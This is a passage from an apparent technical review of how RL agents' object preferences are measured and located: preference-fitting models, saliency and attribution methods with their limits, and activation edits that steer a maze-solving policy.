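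The formula could easily have failed. No set of scores can describe an agent that usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. To test the formula, Brown and Young hid a quarter of each agent's pairs, fitted the scores to the rest and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each hidden pair. On average, the predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of pairs, excluding near-ties. The average covers 298 agents, including those trained with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward.

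The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though they never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training. The scores also give researchers a specific quantity to predict when they change the gain on a channel. Because every training goal was worth the same 1 point, differences in score reflect how far the pursuit of a goal extends to other objects, not the objects' value in units of reward.

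The scale also depends on the maze. If an agent that always prefers A steps on B by accident 20 per cent of the time, its choices give a score difference of only 1.39. Accidents are probably rarer in Brown and Young's more open grids. An experimenter could compare objects with different rewards by varying their distances until the agent chose each equally often.

### How earlier training shapes preferences

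To measure how strongly the agents preferred a single feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that had it. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross was the most preferred feature and black, the colour of the walls, the least. But these preferences depended on the goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

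This differs from the preference for colour that Langosco and colleagues found, but the two games use different shapes, colours and image sizes. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that changing only the seed can reverse an agent's preference. Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for their averages, but a single agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond, could be unusual by chance.

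Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and blocked learning about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Presumably, its preference for red already led it to most red crosses, so it learned little about their shape. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

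### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's latent policy gradients model predicts an agent's choices from the list of goals the agent trained on. It simulates how training changes ten numbers, the latent variables $w$, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights.

An object is a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross. The model gives an object the score

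$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $S$ is a ten-by-ten table of numbers that is the same for all the agents. Brown and Young call it the saliency matrix, but it is unrelated to saliency maps and does not directly measure visual salience. It determines how quickly the agents come to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others.

All ten latent variables start at the same value, $w_0$. For a goal $g$ with no distractor, the probability that the agent reaches it is $p = 1/(1+e^{-v_g})$. The model then adjusts $w$ in 100 small steps of gradient ascent to increase

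$$J = p + \tau\,\bigl[-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second term, weighted by $\tau$, rewards randomness and so stops the model from making the agent perfectly reliable. The gradient is zero when $v_g = 1/\tau$, so each stage raises or lowers the goal's score until it reaches that value. A second stage starts from the first stage's final $w$. To predict a choice between A and B, the model assigns probabilities to A, B and neither in proportion to $e^{v_A}$, $e^{v_B}$ and 1.

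An outer procedure chooses $S$, $\tau$ and $w_0$, 57 numbers in all, to make these predictions match the observed choices of all 298 agents as closely as possible. The best fit had $\tau = 0.698$ and $w_0 = -0.372$. With this $\tau$, the goal's score after training is 1.43 and the predicted chance of reaching the goal is 81 per cent.

Every update without a distractor moves $w$ in the direction $S^\top \phi_g$. If the goal's score rises by $\Delta$, the score of another object $\phi'$ therefore changes by

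$$\Delta \cdot \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^\top \phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^\top \phi_g}$$

This is why Brown and Young interpret $SS^\top$ as a measure of similarity. The more similar an object is to the goal by this measure, the more of the goal's new score it gains.

The fitted numbers show how the model produces blocking. The table shows how much red and cross each contribute to an object's score, calculated for training that runs until the score settles.

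| Training | Red | Cross | Red cross in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −1.38 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 1.43 |

Without earlier training, the score of the red cross has to rise by 2.82, and most of the increase goes to the cross shape. After training on the red diamond, the score has to rise by only 1.47, because red already contributes 0.67. The cross shape ends up contributing 0.28 instead of 1.63, even though both agents now value the red cross equally. The contribution of the diamond shape falls only from 0.76 to 0.71 during the second stage, so the first preference persists.

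The model also predicts choices between objects that the agent never saw in training. For an agent trained only on the red cross, a blue cross scores 0.57 and a red plus scores −1.02. If the agent reaches one of the two, the model predicts an 83 per cent chance that it will be the blue cross.

### How well the model fits

Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Guessing all three outcomes with equal probability gave 0.368, and the model gave 0.151. No model that adds up feature values in this way could score below 0.125, even if it were fitted to each agent separately, so the model achieved about 89 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing. The model predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, or 79.0 per cent counting only episodes in which the agent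 reached one of the two.

The model also worked on agents that were not used to fit it. With a quarter of the training histories held out, the mismatch was 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted it only to single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones, the mismatch was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal guessing. A version that used only the last goal did much worse, at 0.264, which confirms that earlier training matters.

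The evidence for the simulated order of training is weaker. A version of the model that treated the two stages as simultaneous fitted the full data almost as well, at 0.153. Brown and Young accept that order explains only a small part of the variation and that their model may not yet capture it fully. The successful predictions mainly support the idea that preferences are sums of feature values and depend on the whole training history.

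The diagonal of $SS^\top$ measures how strongly each feature drives generalisation. The cross has 8.9, the ring and plus both have 6.1, blue has 4.8, red has 4.5 and the diamond has 3.5. The diamond is weaker than either colour, so shape doesn't always have a stronger effect than colour. But after training on a red diamond, the model still gives the two features similar contributions, 0.76 for the diamond and 0.67 for red, so it doesn't reproduce the strong preference for red objects in the agent trained on that goal. Off the diagonal, the circle and the filled diamond have a similarity of 1.3, perhaps because both look like solid blobs in a cell 16 pixels wide.

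### From choices to the network

Brown and Young inferred the latent variables entirely by fitting the agents' choices, without measuring any activations or weights. A good fit does not mean that the network contains ten corresponding quantities. The entries of $SS^\top$ also do not show that two features activate similar channels, because two shapes could activate separate channels and still lead to similar choices if the readout treats them alike.

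The agents' network has three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 512 units. One set of readout weights converts the activity of these units into scores for the four moves, and another converts it into a value estimate. Stronger visual responses and larger readout weights can produce the same behaviour, so choices alone can't show whether a preference for crosses arises in the convolutional layers, the 512-unit layer or the readout weights for the moves.

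The same ambiguity arises when an old preference persists after training moves to new objects. When an agent moves from blue diamonds to red crosses, a ReLU unit that responds only to blue stays inactive throughout the second stage. Its outgoing weights receive no gradient, so the old preference can remain in the readout. The preference can also persist because the filters that respond strongly to blue have barely changed. In either case, the agent would walk to the same blue objects and receive the same scores.

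## Measuring which objects drive the agent's outputs

An agent's choices between pairs of objects reveal its general preferences, but most frames of a game contain many objects at once, such as the dots and ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. To explain a particular move or a sudden drop in the critic's estimate, an analyst needs to know which objects affected that output. Some methods for identifying them change the frame and recompute the output, while others trace the output back through the network.

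### Removing an object

In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) painted over an object with the background colour and measured the effect on the action value:

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $s$ is the original frame, $s_o$ is the frame without the object, and $a$ is the action the agent chose. Suppose $Q(s,a)$ is 5.0. If painting over a dot lowers the value to 3.5, then $w = +1.5$, and Li and colleagues would call the dot a good object. If painting over a ghost raises the value to 6.0, then $w = -1.0$, and they would call the ghost a bad object.

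In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer, Li and colleagues point out that the method works with any existing deep reinforcement learning system. The method needs a way to find the objects, so Li and colleagues made a small picture of each object by hand and searched the frame for matches. They say it takes two runs of the network per object, although all the objects can share one run on the original frame.

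Li and colleagues also changed how the agents trained, dividing all rewards by the largest one, which preserves their relative sizes. Atari agents often train with reward clipping instead, which turns every reward above 1 into 1. An object worth 10 points and one worth 200 then give the same reward, so training gives the agent no signal to rank them by points.

Although $w$ has a sign, it isn't the same as object value. In the maze with the blue key five steps away and the red key one step away, the red key adds nothing to the state value of 5.9, so erasing it has no effect if the network's estimates are perfect. Erasing the blue key has an effect of 4.1, because the red key is still there and the state value falls only to 1.8.

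The result also depends on which output is measured. Stepping onto the red key ends the game and has an action value of 1.8. If the blue key lies in the opposite direction, the same step without the red key would take the agent one step farther from the blue key and would be worth $10 \times 0.9^7$, or 4.8. So $w$ is $-3.0$ for this action, and the red key counts as a bad object even though it gives 2 points. Removal measures an object's effect on one output given everything else in the frame, so if there were two blue keys at the same distance, erasing either one would change nothing.

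### Blurring patches and following gradients

Analysts can test small patches of the image instead of whole objects, so they don't have to decide in advance what counts as an object. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides saliency maps for agents into those based on perturbation, gradients and attention mechanisms, and notes that most experiments with them used Atari games.

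*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) introduced a perturbation that blurs the frame around one pixel at a time, so that the network can no longer tell exactly where things are. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used this method and gave each location $(i,j)$ the score

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \rVert^2$$

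where $I$ is the frame, $\Phi(I,i,j)$ is the frame with the blur, and $\pi_u$ lists the actor's scores for the actions before it converts them into probabilities. To save time, they blurred only every fifth pixel in each direction.

If blurring an object lowers the score for moving left by 1 and raises the score for moving right by 1, then $S = 1$. The opposite change also gives $S = 1$ because squaring removes the sign, so a treasure the agent approaches and a trap it avoids can be equally bright in the map. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* also maps how blurring changes the critic's output, and shows the two maps in different colours because a region can affect one output and not the other.

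Other methods keep the sign of the change. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares the blur with three alternatives, including one that covers patches completely and one that applies many random masks. When patches are covered, each patch's importance is $1 - q(I')$, where $q(I')$ is the action value with that patch covered. This ranks patches in the same order as the drop in action value, $q(I) - q(I')$, because $q(I)$ is the same for every patch.

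A gradient map takes the derivative of the chosen action's value with respect to each pixel, $w = \partial Q / \partial s$. It is quick to compute, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes in colour and does not show how removing an object would change the value. In an example from Ms. Pac-Man, Li and colleagues found that the gradient map picked out only a vague region, while object removal gave a separate result for each object. Guo and colleagues avoided gradient maps because these can highlight regions that contain nothing relevant to the task.

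Even a good saliency map can contain patterns unrelated to reward. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games, with five seeds per game, and compared their maps with a model's predictions of where expert players look. The correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterwards. The untrained networks already responded more to visually salient parts of the image, so an analyst needs an untrained network's map as a baseline.

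Agents trained with different discount factors can respond to different objects. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 responded mainly to the ball. Those with a discount factor of 0.9999 responded mainly to the displayed number of lives, which matters only much later in the game. All the agents were tested on the same images, so this difference must have come from training.

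### Dividing the critic's estimate among hidden features

Perturbation treats the network as a single unit, whereas attribution from a hidden layer can also show which channels an object acts through. The most detailed application of this kind of attribution to an agent is in CoinRun. The agent used a simplified IMPALA network with five convolutional layers and no residual connections, and trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its only reward was for reaching the coin and the discount factor was 0.999, so the critic's estimate was close to the probability of completing the level.

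Let $A(x)$ be the activations of the third convolutional layer for frame $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network up to the value output, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The attribution is

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. This method, called integrated gradients, scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values. At each point along the way, the gradient measures how much a small increase in each activation would change the estimate. Multiplying the average gradient by the activation gives that activation's share. The shares add up exactly to $V(x) - F(0)$.

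An example with a single unit shows why the path matters. Suppose a coin gives the unit an activation of 3, and the later layers compute $F(a) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At 3 the gradient is zero, so the ordinary gradient attributes nothing to the coin. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest. Its average is one third, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct attribution of 1. The CoinRun developers approximated the integral with ten points, which would give 0.9 here.

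This produces a share for every channel at every position, which is too many numbers to read. The developers collected the shares from a few thousand frames in a table with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table using a few fixed mixtures of channels. This method can't handle negative numbers, so they put the positive and negative parts of the shares in separate rows.

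The image patches that activated each mixture most showed what it represented. When one frame was reduced to four mixtures, the mixtures corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Most mixtures consisted almost entirely of a single channel, as expected from a dedicated-channel code. But the coin mixture also responded to a white square in the top left corner that indicates the agent's speed, so the channels were not purely dedicated to one object.

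The agent failed about one level in 200, and the developers used attribution to work out why. In one level, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The network had no memory, so the buzzsaw stopped affecting its outputs. The agent drifted towards it in mid-air and could not avoid it when it reappeared. In another, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. The developers also found frames where the critic made mistakes. Its estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the crouching agent itself activated the buzzsaw feature.

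### Testing an attribution by editing the network

If a mixture carries the information about buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them. The developers changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored any activation along the mixture's direction. Because most mixtures were close to a single channel, this was roughly the same as disconnecting that channel. They tested each edited network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

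| Network and levels | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw mixture | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy mixture | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had specific effects, though the enemy edit also increased failures from right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The buzzsaw edit raised buzzsaw failures by only 12 percentage points, while making buzzsaws invisible raised them by about 32 (last row), so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure never removed more than about half of this ability without damaging other abilities.

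These results confirm that the features matter for avoiding objects, but the sign of an attribution is less reliable. It was usually positive for coins and negative for hazards, yet in one frame the buzzsaw feature had positive and negative attributions at neighbouring positions. The developers suspected that correlations in the levels caused this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If reaching the end should raise the critic's estimate by 2 percentage points, one network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would produce the same estimate, but the wall's attribution would be positive in the first network and negative in the second.

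How well the method worked also depended on how many levels the network was trained on. The developers trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of the features made sense. Their ratings ranged from 4 to 53 per cent for networks trained on 100 levels, and from 70 to 96 per cent for those trained on 100,000. The researchers could sometimes guess which network they were rating, so the developers treat these figures as illustrative.

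The choice of frames also affects which features the method finds. Other researchers applied it to an agent that ignored coins placed away from the end of the level, and used frames from these altered levels both to choose the mixtures and to calculate the attributions. The lead developer of the CoinRun analysis pointed out that the coin feature might still have had some attribution, but too little for the factorisation to select it. Choosing the mixtures on normal levels and then calculating attributions on the altered ones would test this. The altered levels also lacked the squares that indicate speed, so the coin's position was not the only change.

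According to the same comment, the coin might affect the critic less either because its channel responded less or because later layers gave that response less weight. Neither attribution alone nor the agent's choices can distinguish between these explanations.

### Do the explanations hold up?

The CoinRun developers tested their interpretation by editing the network, but this is unusual. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. All the claims treated bright areas of the maps as the focus of the agent's attention, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some seemed impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

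Atrey and colleagues also objected to changing pixels directly. Blurring or covering part of a frame can create an image that the game would never produce, and the network's response to it may be meaningless. They instead used versions of Atari games in which they could change the internal state and then draw a normal frame. If an explanation is based on a concept, it should still hold after a change that preserves that concept. They trained agents with A2C, a relative of PPO, and made gradient, perturbation and object-removal saliency maps.

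In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, which people take as evidence that the agent aims the ball through tunnels. If it does, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Reflecting the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either. The original map may still have been accurate, because the agent's outputs may depend on a gap more in some places than in others, but that isn't what people mean when they say the agent aims at tunnels.

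The researchers then tested Amidar, a game in which the player covers a set of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. In four tests, they reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, mostly because it died early, but the salience of the score followed nearly the same course as before. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The saliency map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but the score's brightness on the map was a poor guide to how much changing it would hurt the agent's performance.

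Atrey and colleagues last tested the impression, formed by watching saliency maps, that Amidar's enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Their measurements did not support it. In 1,000 frames, salience fell with distance for one of the five enemies (a correlation of −0.28) but rose for another (0.12). When they moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant.

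Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their tests show that a convincing map can lead to a wrong explanation. They studied only two games and one type of agent, so the tests don't show how often explanations based on these maps fail in general.

### Turning maps into measurements

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to meet these objections without giving up saliency maps. They replaced pictures with a number for each object, which they call its attention. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from an output and divides it among the units of the layer below according to their contributions. It repeats this down to the pixels. The attention to object $o$ is

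$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $X$ is a set of 50 labelled inputs, and $S$ contains the units in the last hidden layer that together account for at least 90 per cent of the output. $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that unit, and $P_o$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object. For example, suppose two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. If the ball's pixels have a total relevance of 0.5 to the first unit and 0.2 to the second, the ball's attention is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.38$.

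For the games, Beylier and colleagues used a rule that passes on only positive contributions, so the resulting profile has no sign and cannot show whether the agent wants an object or avoids it.

The five safeguards are adding up saliency by object, comparing agents trained under different conditions, testing the agents' behaviour, tracking the saliency profile throughout training, and repeating the analysis with other saliency methods. Comparing agents matters because the saliency method is itself biased toward some objects, such as larger ones. If all the agents see the same images, this bias should affect them similarly, and any difference between their profiles must come from their weights.

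Beylier and colleagues' clearest test of how reward affects attention uses two versions of Pong, each with two balls. In both, ball B1 follows the usual rules: the agent gets 1 point for getting it past the opponent and loses 1 for letting it through. In Distractor Pong, ball B2 has no effect on the reward. In Dual Pong, the agent gets 1 point each time it hits B2 and loses 1 if it misses. They trained 50 agents on each version. The Distractor agents attended more to B1, and the Dual agents more to B2. The separation between the two groups' profiles was 0.97 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

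In a behavioural test, 20 agents from each version completed 100 trials in which they could interact with either ball but not both. The agents usually went for the ball that received more attention. The Distractor agents still sometimes went for B2, which had kept some attention even though it gave no reward. The gradient and perturbation methods showed the same preferences less clearly and assigned more than 60 per cent of the saliency to the background.

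The balls' appearance is unlikely to explain the result. One ball is nearly white and the other yellow, but preprocessing turns the frames grey, and the usual conversion gives the balls brightness values of 236 and 226 out of 255. When Beylier and colleagues swapped the colours and trained 20 new agents on each version, the pattern stayed the same. This was a weak test, though, because the two greys are so similar.

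A bigger problem is that B2's movement changed along with its reward. B2 passes through the opponent's paddle in Dual Pong but bounces off it in Distractor Pong, so some of the shift in attention could reflect the different movement. The agent also gets B2's reward as soon as it hits B2, but gets B1's only after B1 passes the opponent, so the experiment can't show whether attention follows the amount of reward or how soon it arrives.

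The Breakout results link attention to behaviour more directly. By the end of training, DQN and a related algorithm gave the bricks about 60 per cent of their attention, while PPO and A2C gave them about 20 per cent. Changing the bricks' colour made the DQN agents fail almost completely but had little effect on the PPO and A2C agents. Changing the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

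A larger buffer of stored experience increased DQN's attention to bricks from about 25 to 60 per cent. How an agent reuses its experience can therefore change how much an object influences it, even if the object's reward stays the same.

### Attention weights in driving agents

Some networks have an explicit attention mechanism, whose weights an analyst can read directly. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) compared these weights in three simulated driving agents. The agents receive 280 tokens instead of pixels. Each token is a list of numbers that describes, for example, a nearby vehicle or a point on the road. At each step, the attention weights add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the network's summary of the scene.

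The basic agent received only penalties in training, for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The minimal agent also had a reward for progress along its route and a penalty for leaving it. The complete agent had further terms for comfort, speeding and coming close to a collision. The ten tokens for the planned route received 7.1 per cent of the attention in the basic agent, 33.5 per cent in the minimal agent and 16.4 per cent in the complete agent.

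A category can receive more attention simply because it has more tokens. Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore divided each category's share of attention by its share of the tokens. In the complete agent, the road received 52.1 per cent of the attention but had 200 of the 280 tokens, a ratio of 0.73. The route had only 3.6 per cent of the tokens and a ratio of 4.6.

The same calculation weakens two of their interpretations. They describe the route as nearly irrelevant to the basic agent, but its 7.1 per cent share of attention gives it a score of 2.0, or twice the average attention per token. They also emphasise the complete agent's attention to other road users. These received an average of 5.6 per cent of the attention across an average of 40 tokens, which gives them a score of 0.39, lower than the road's. The correction doesn't affect comparisons of one category across agents, so the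 route still received about twice as much attention in the minimal agent as in the complete one.

Attention to other road users rose with the risk of a collision. Within drives where risk varied substantially, the correlation between the two averaged 0.29 for the complete agent. It fell to 0.09 when Benabdelouahad and colleagues pooled the steps of all the drives, because baseline risk and attention differed between drives. They also report that the complete agent gave other road users 151 per cent more attention than the minimal agent did in calm periods, but this average covers only the 16 of 26 drives in which it gave them more.

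The study examined one network for each reward, and it tested the basic agent on only three drives, compared with 50 for each of the others. Using the same random seed did not remove chance differences, because the agents drove differently and gathered different experience. The complete agent had several extra reward terms, so the comparison can't show which one caused a change.

Attention weights also differ from influence on the output, because a token can have a high weight even if later layers use little of what it contributes. Benabdelouahad and colleagues say they are studying how the reward shapes the distribution of attention, not explaining decisions. To show that a token affects a decision, they would have to remove or change the token.

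### The same influence from different codes

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show how the network encodes an object's importance. Suppose again that the red key activates three channels at 4, 2 and 0. These channels are silent without the key, and the critic sums their responses with a weight of 1 each, so the key adds 6 to the critic's estimate. After the key's reward goes up and the agent trains again, the key adds 9. A gain of 1.5 on every channel, an offset of 1 on every channel or a change in the critic's readout weights could each produce this increase.

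| What changed | Responses | Weights | Attribution to each channel | Effect of removing the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative gain | 6, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 6, 3, 0 | 9 |
| Additive offset | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 9 |
| Readout only | 4, 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6, 3, 0 | 9 |

Object removal gives the same result in every row. Attribution to the hidden channels distinguishes the offset from the gain and the readout, but gives identical results for those two. This is because each channel's share in a linear critic is its response multiplied by its weight. An analyst can use attribution to find the channels through which the key affects the critic, but has to compare those channels' responses before and after the change in reward to tell whether the visual code has changed.

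## Locating and editing the channels that track one goal object

Comparing the channels that track an object under different rewards requires finding them first. One way is to move the object, keep the rest of the image the same and look for channels whose activity moves with it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* with a network that controls a mouse in Procgen's Maze, where the only goal object is a piece of cheese.

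The agent is one of fifteen that Langosco and colleagues trained with PPO, and it uses the IMPALA design with 3.5 million parameters. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed towards the top-right corner.

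### The decision square

These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner often start together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. This is a good place to measure the effect of an edit, because both goals require the same moves before that square.

Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was correct in 71.4 per cent of 5,239 mazes with a decision square. Using three distances to predict the outcome raised the accuracy to 82.4 per cent: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to pursue the cheese as each distance grew.

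The last of the three is odd because an agent that discounts reward by the step should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing the cheese nearby encourages the agent to pursue it, but their results for the other agents are mixed. Across thirteen of the fifteen agents, the fitted effect of this distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one, while the other two effects had the same sign in all thirteen. How much the cheese matters to the agent therefore depends on where the cheese is, which makes it harder to separate importance from position inside the network.

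### Moving only the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined the output of the first residual unit in the second block, about halfway through the network. This output has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers placed the cheese at different points in the same maze and compared each channel's maps. In channel 55, a patch of positive activation moved with the cheese. The channel's values are usually about 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere, with negative values possible because the output has not yet gone through a ReLU.

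The researchers found 11 channels by eye that follow the cheese. This alone is weak evidence that the channels affect the agent's behaviour. A filter that detects any feature of the cheese, even just its yellow colour, will respond wherever the cheese goes, and later layers may ignore that response. Visual inspection can also miss channels that respond only slightly to the cheese.

### Resampling the eleven channels

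Mini and colleagues used resampling to test whether the later layers depend on these channels. They ran the network on maze A up to the chosen layer, replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from maze B, left the other 117 channels unchanged, and let the later layers compute the action.

If the 11 channels carry only the cheese's position, replacing their activations in maze A with those from maze B should not change the agent's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if all the walls are different. If the cheese is somewhere else in maze B, the agent should act as though the cheese were at that location in maze A.

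Across 200 mazes, resampling these channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases. The later layers must therefore use these channels to some extent. We shouldn't expect a change in every case, because the old and new positions can require the same move, and the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway. The other 117 channels may also still contain some information about the real cheese.

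With the cheese in the same place in both mazes, the most likely action still changed in 11 per cent of cases, which the cheese's position can't explain. Either the channels also carry something else that affects the choice, such as the position of nearby walls, or mixing activations from two mazes disturbs the later layers. The difference between the 40 per cent and this 11 per cent, 29 percentage points, is therefore a better estimate of the effect of position than the 40 per cent alone.

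Mini and colleagues also resampled 11 other randomly chosen channels. For this comparison, they used the first 30 mazes and averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the channels that track it. Even for those channels, the effect was 0.88 when the cheese stayed in the same place, about 70 per cent of the 1.26 measured when it moved. Mini and colleagues admit that the effect of position is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect that they picked channels with an unusually large effect on the agent's actions in general. The average also includes many squares where the right move is the same wherever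 the cheese is, which makes the effect of position look smaller.

### Drawing the agent to a chosen square

If the later layers use a peak in channel 55 to locate the cheese, an artificial peak should attract the agent. Mini and colleagues picked a target square, set the corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often walked to the target and ignored the real cheese.

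To measure this for every square, they removed the cheese and calculated the normalised path probability. For a direct path of $n$ steps, where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$, this is

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing only channel 55 gave an average $P$ of 0.647. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels raised the average to 0.695. These figures are typical probabilities per step, so the chance of walking straight to the target is much lower. On a ten-step path, the agent would avoid any wrong or idle move only 1.3 per cent of the time at 0.647 per step and 2.6 per cent at 0.695, though it might still arrive after some detours.

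The edit works worst for targets far from the route between the agent's starting point and the top-right corner. The unedited agent also rarely goes to those places, so Mini and colleagues divided the probability of reaching a target with the edit by the probability without it. The ratio was above 1 at every distance from the route, so the edit made even distant targets more attractive, but often not enough to overcome the agent's existing tendencies.

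Putting real cheese on the target attracted the agent more than any of the edits did, so the network probably also detects cheese through channels outside the 11. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could still avoid many buzzsaws after its developers removed the buzzsaw feature.

### Adding and subtracting a difference in activations

Instead of choosing channels by hand, an experimenter can compare the whole layer with and without the object. Let $A(m, x)$ be the activations for maze $m$ with the cheese at $x$, and let $A(m, \varnothing)$ be those for the same maze without cheese. The mouse is at its starting square in both. The cheese vector is

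$$c = A(m, x) - A(m, \varnothing)$$

The edit adds $\alpha c$ to the layer's activations at every step. Setting $\alpha = -1$ exactly reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese when the mouse is at the starting square, but not necessarily at other squares, because the activations change as the mouse moves.

Subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes, while adding it changed almost nothing. This makes more sense if the vector encodes the presence of cheese at a particular place, since the agent already detects the cheese and a stronger signal would add little. If the vector encoded a desire for cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to move towards the cheese.

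Two other results support this reading. In many mazes, the agent made the same moves after the subtraction as it did when there was no cheese, although Mini and colleagues show an exception. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

Turner, who supervised the project, made a second vector, this one for the top-right corner. He opened a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered one. Adding this vector attracted the agent to the corner, and adding it at half strength had a smaller effect. In one maze, a coefficient of 20 pushed the agent down and to the left instead. Subtracting the corner vector had almost no effect, which Turner could not explain. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both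 effects.

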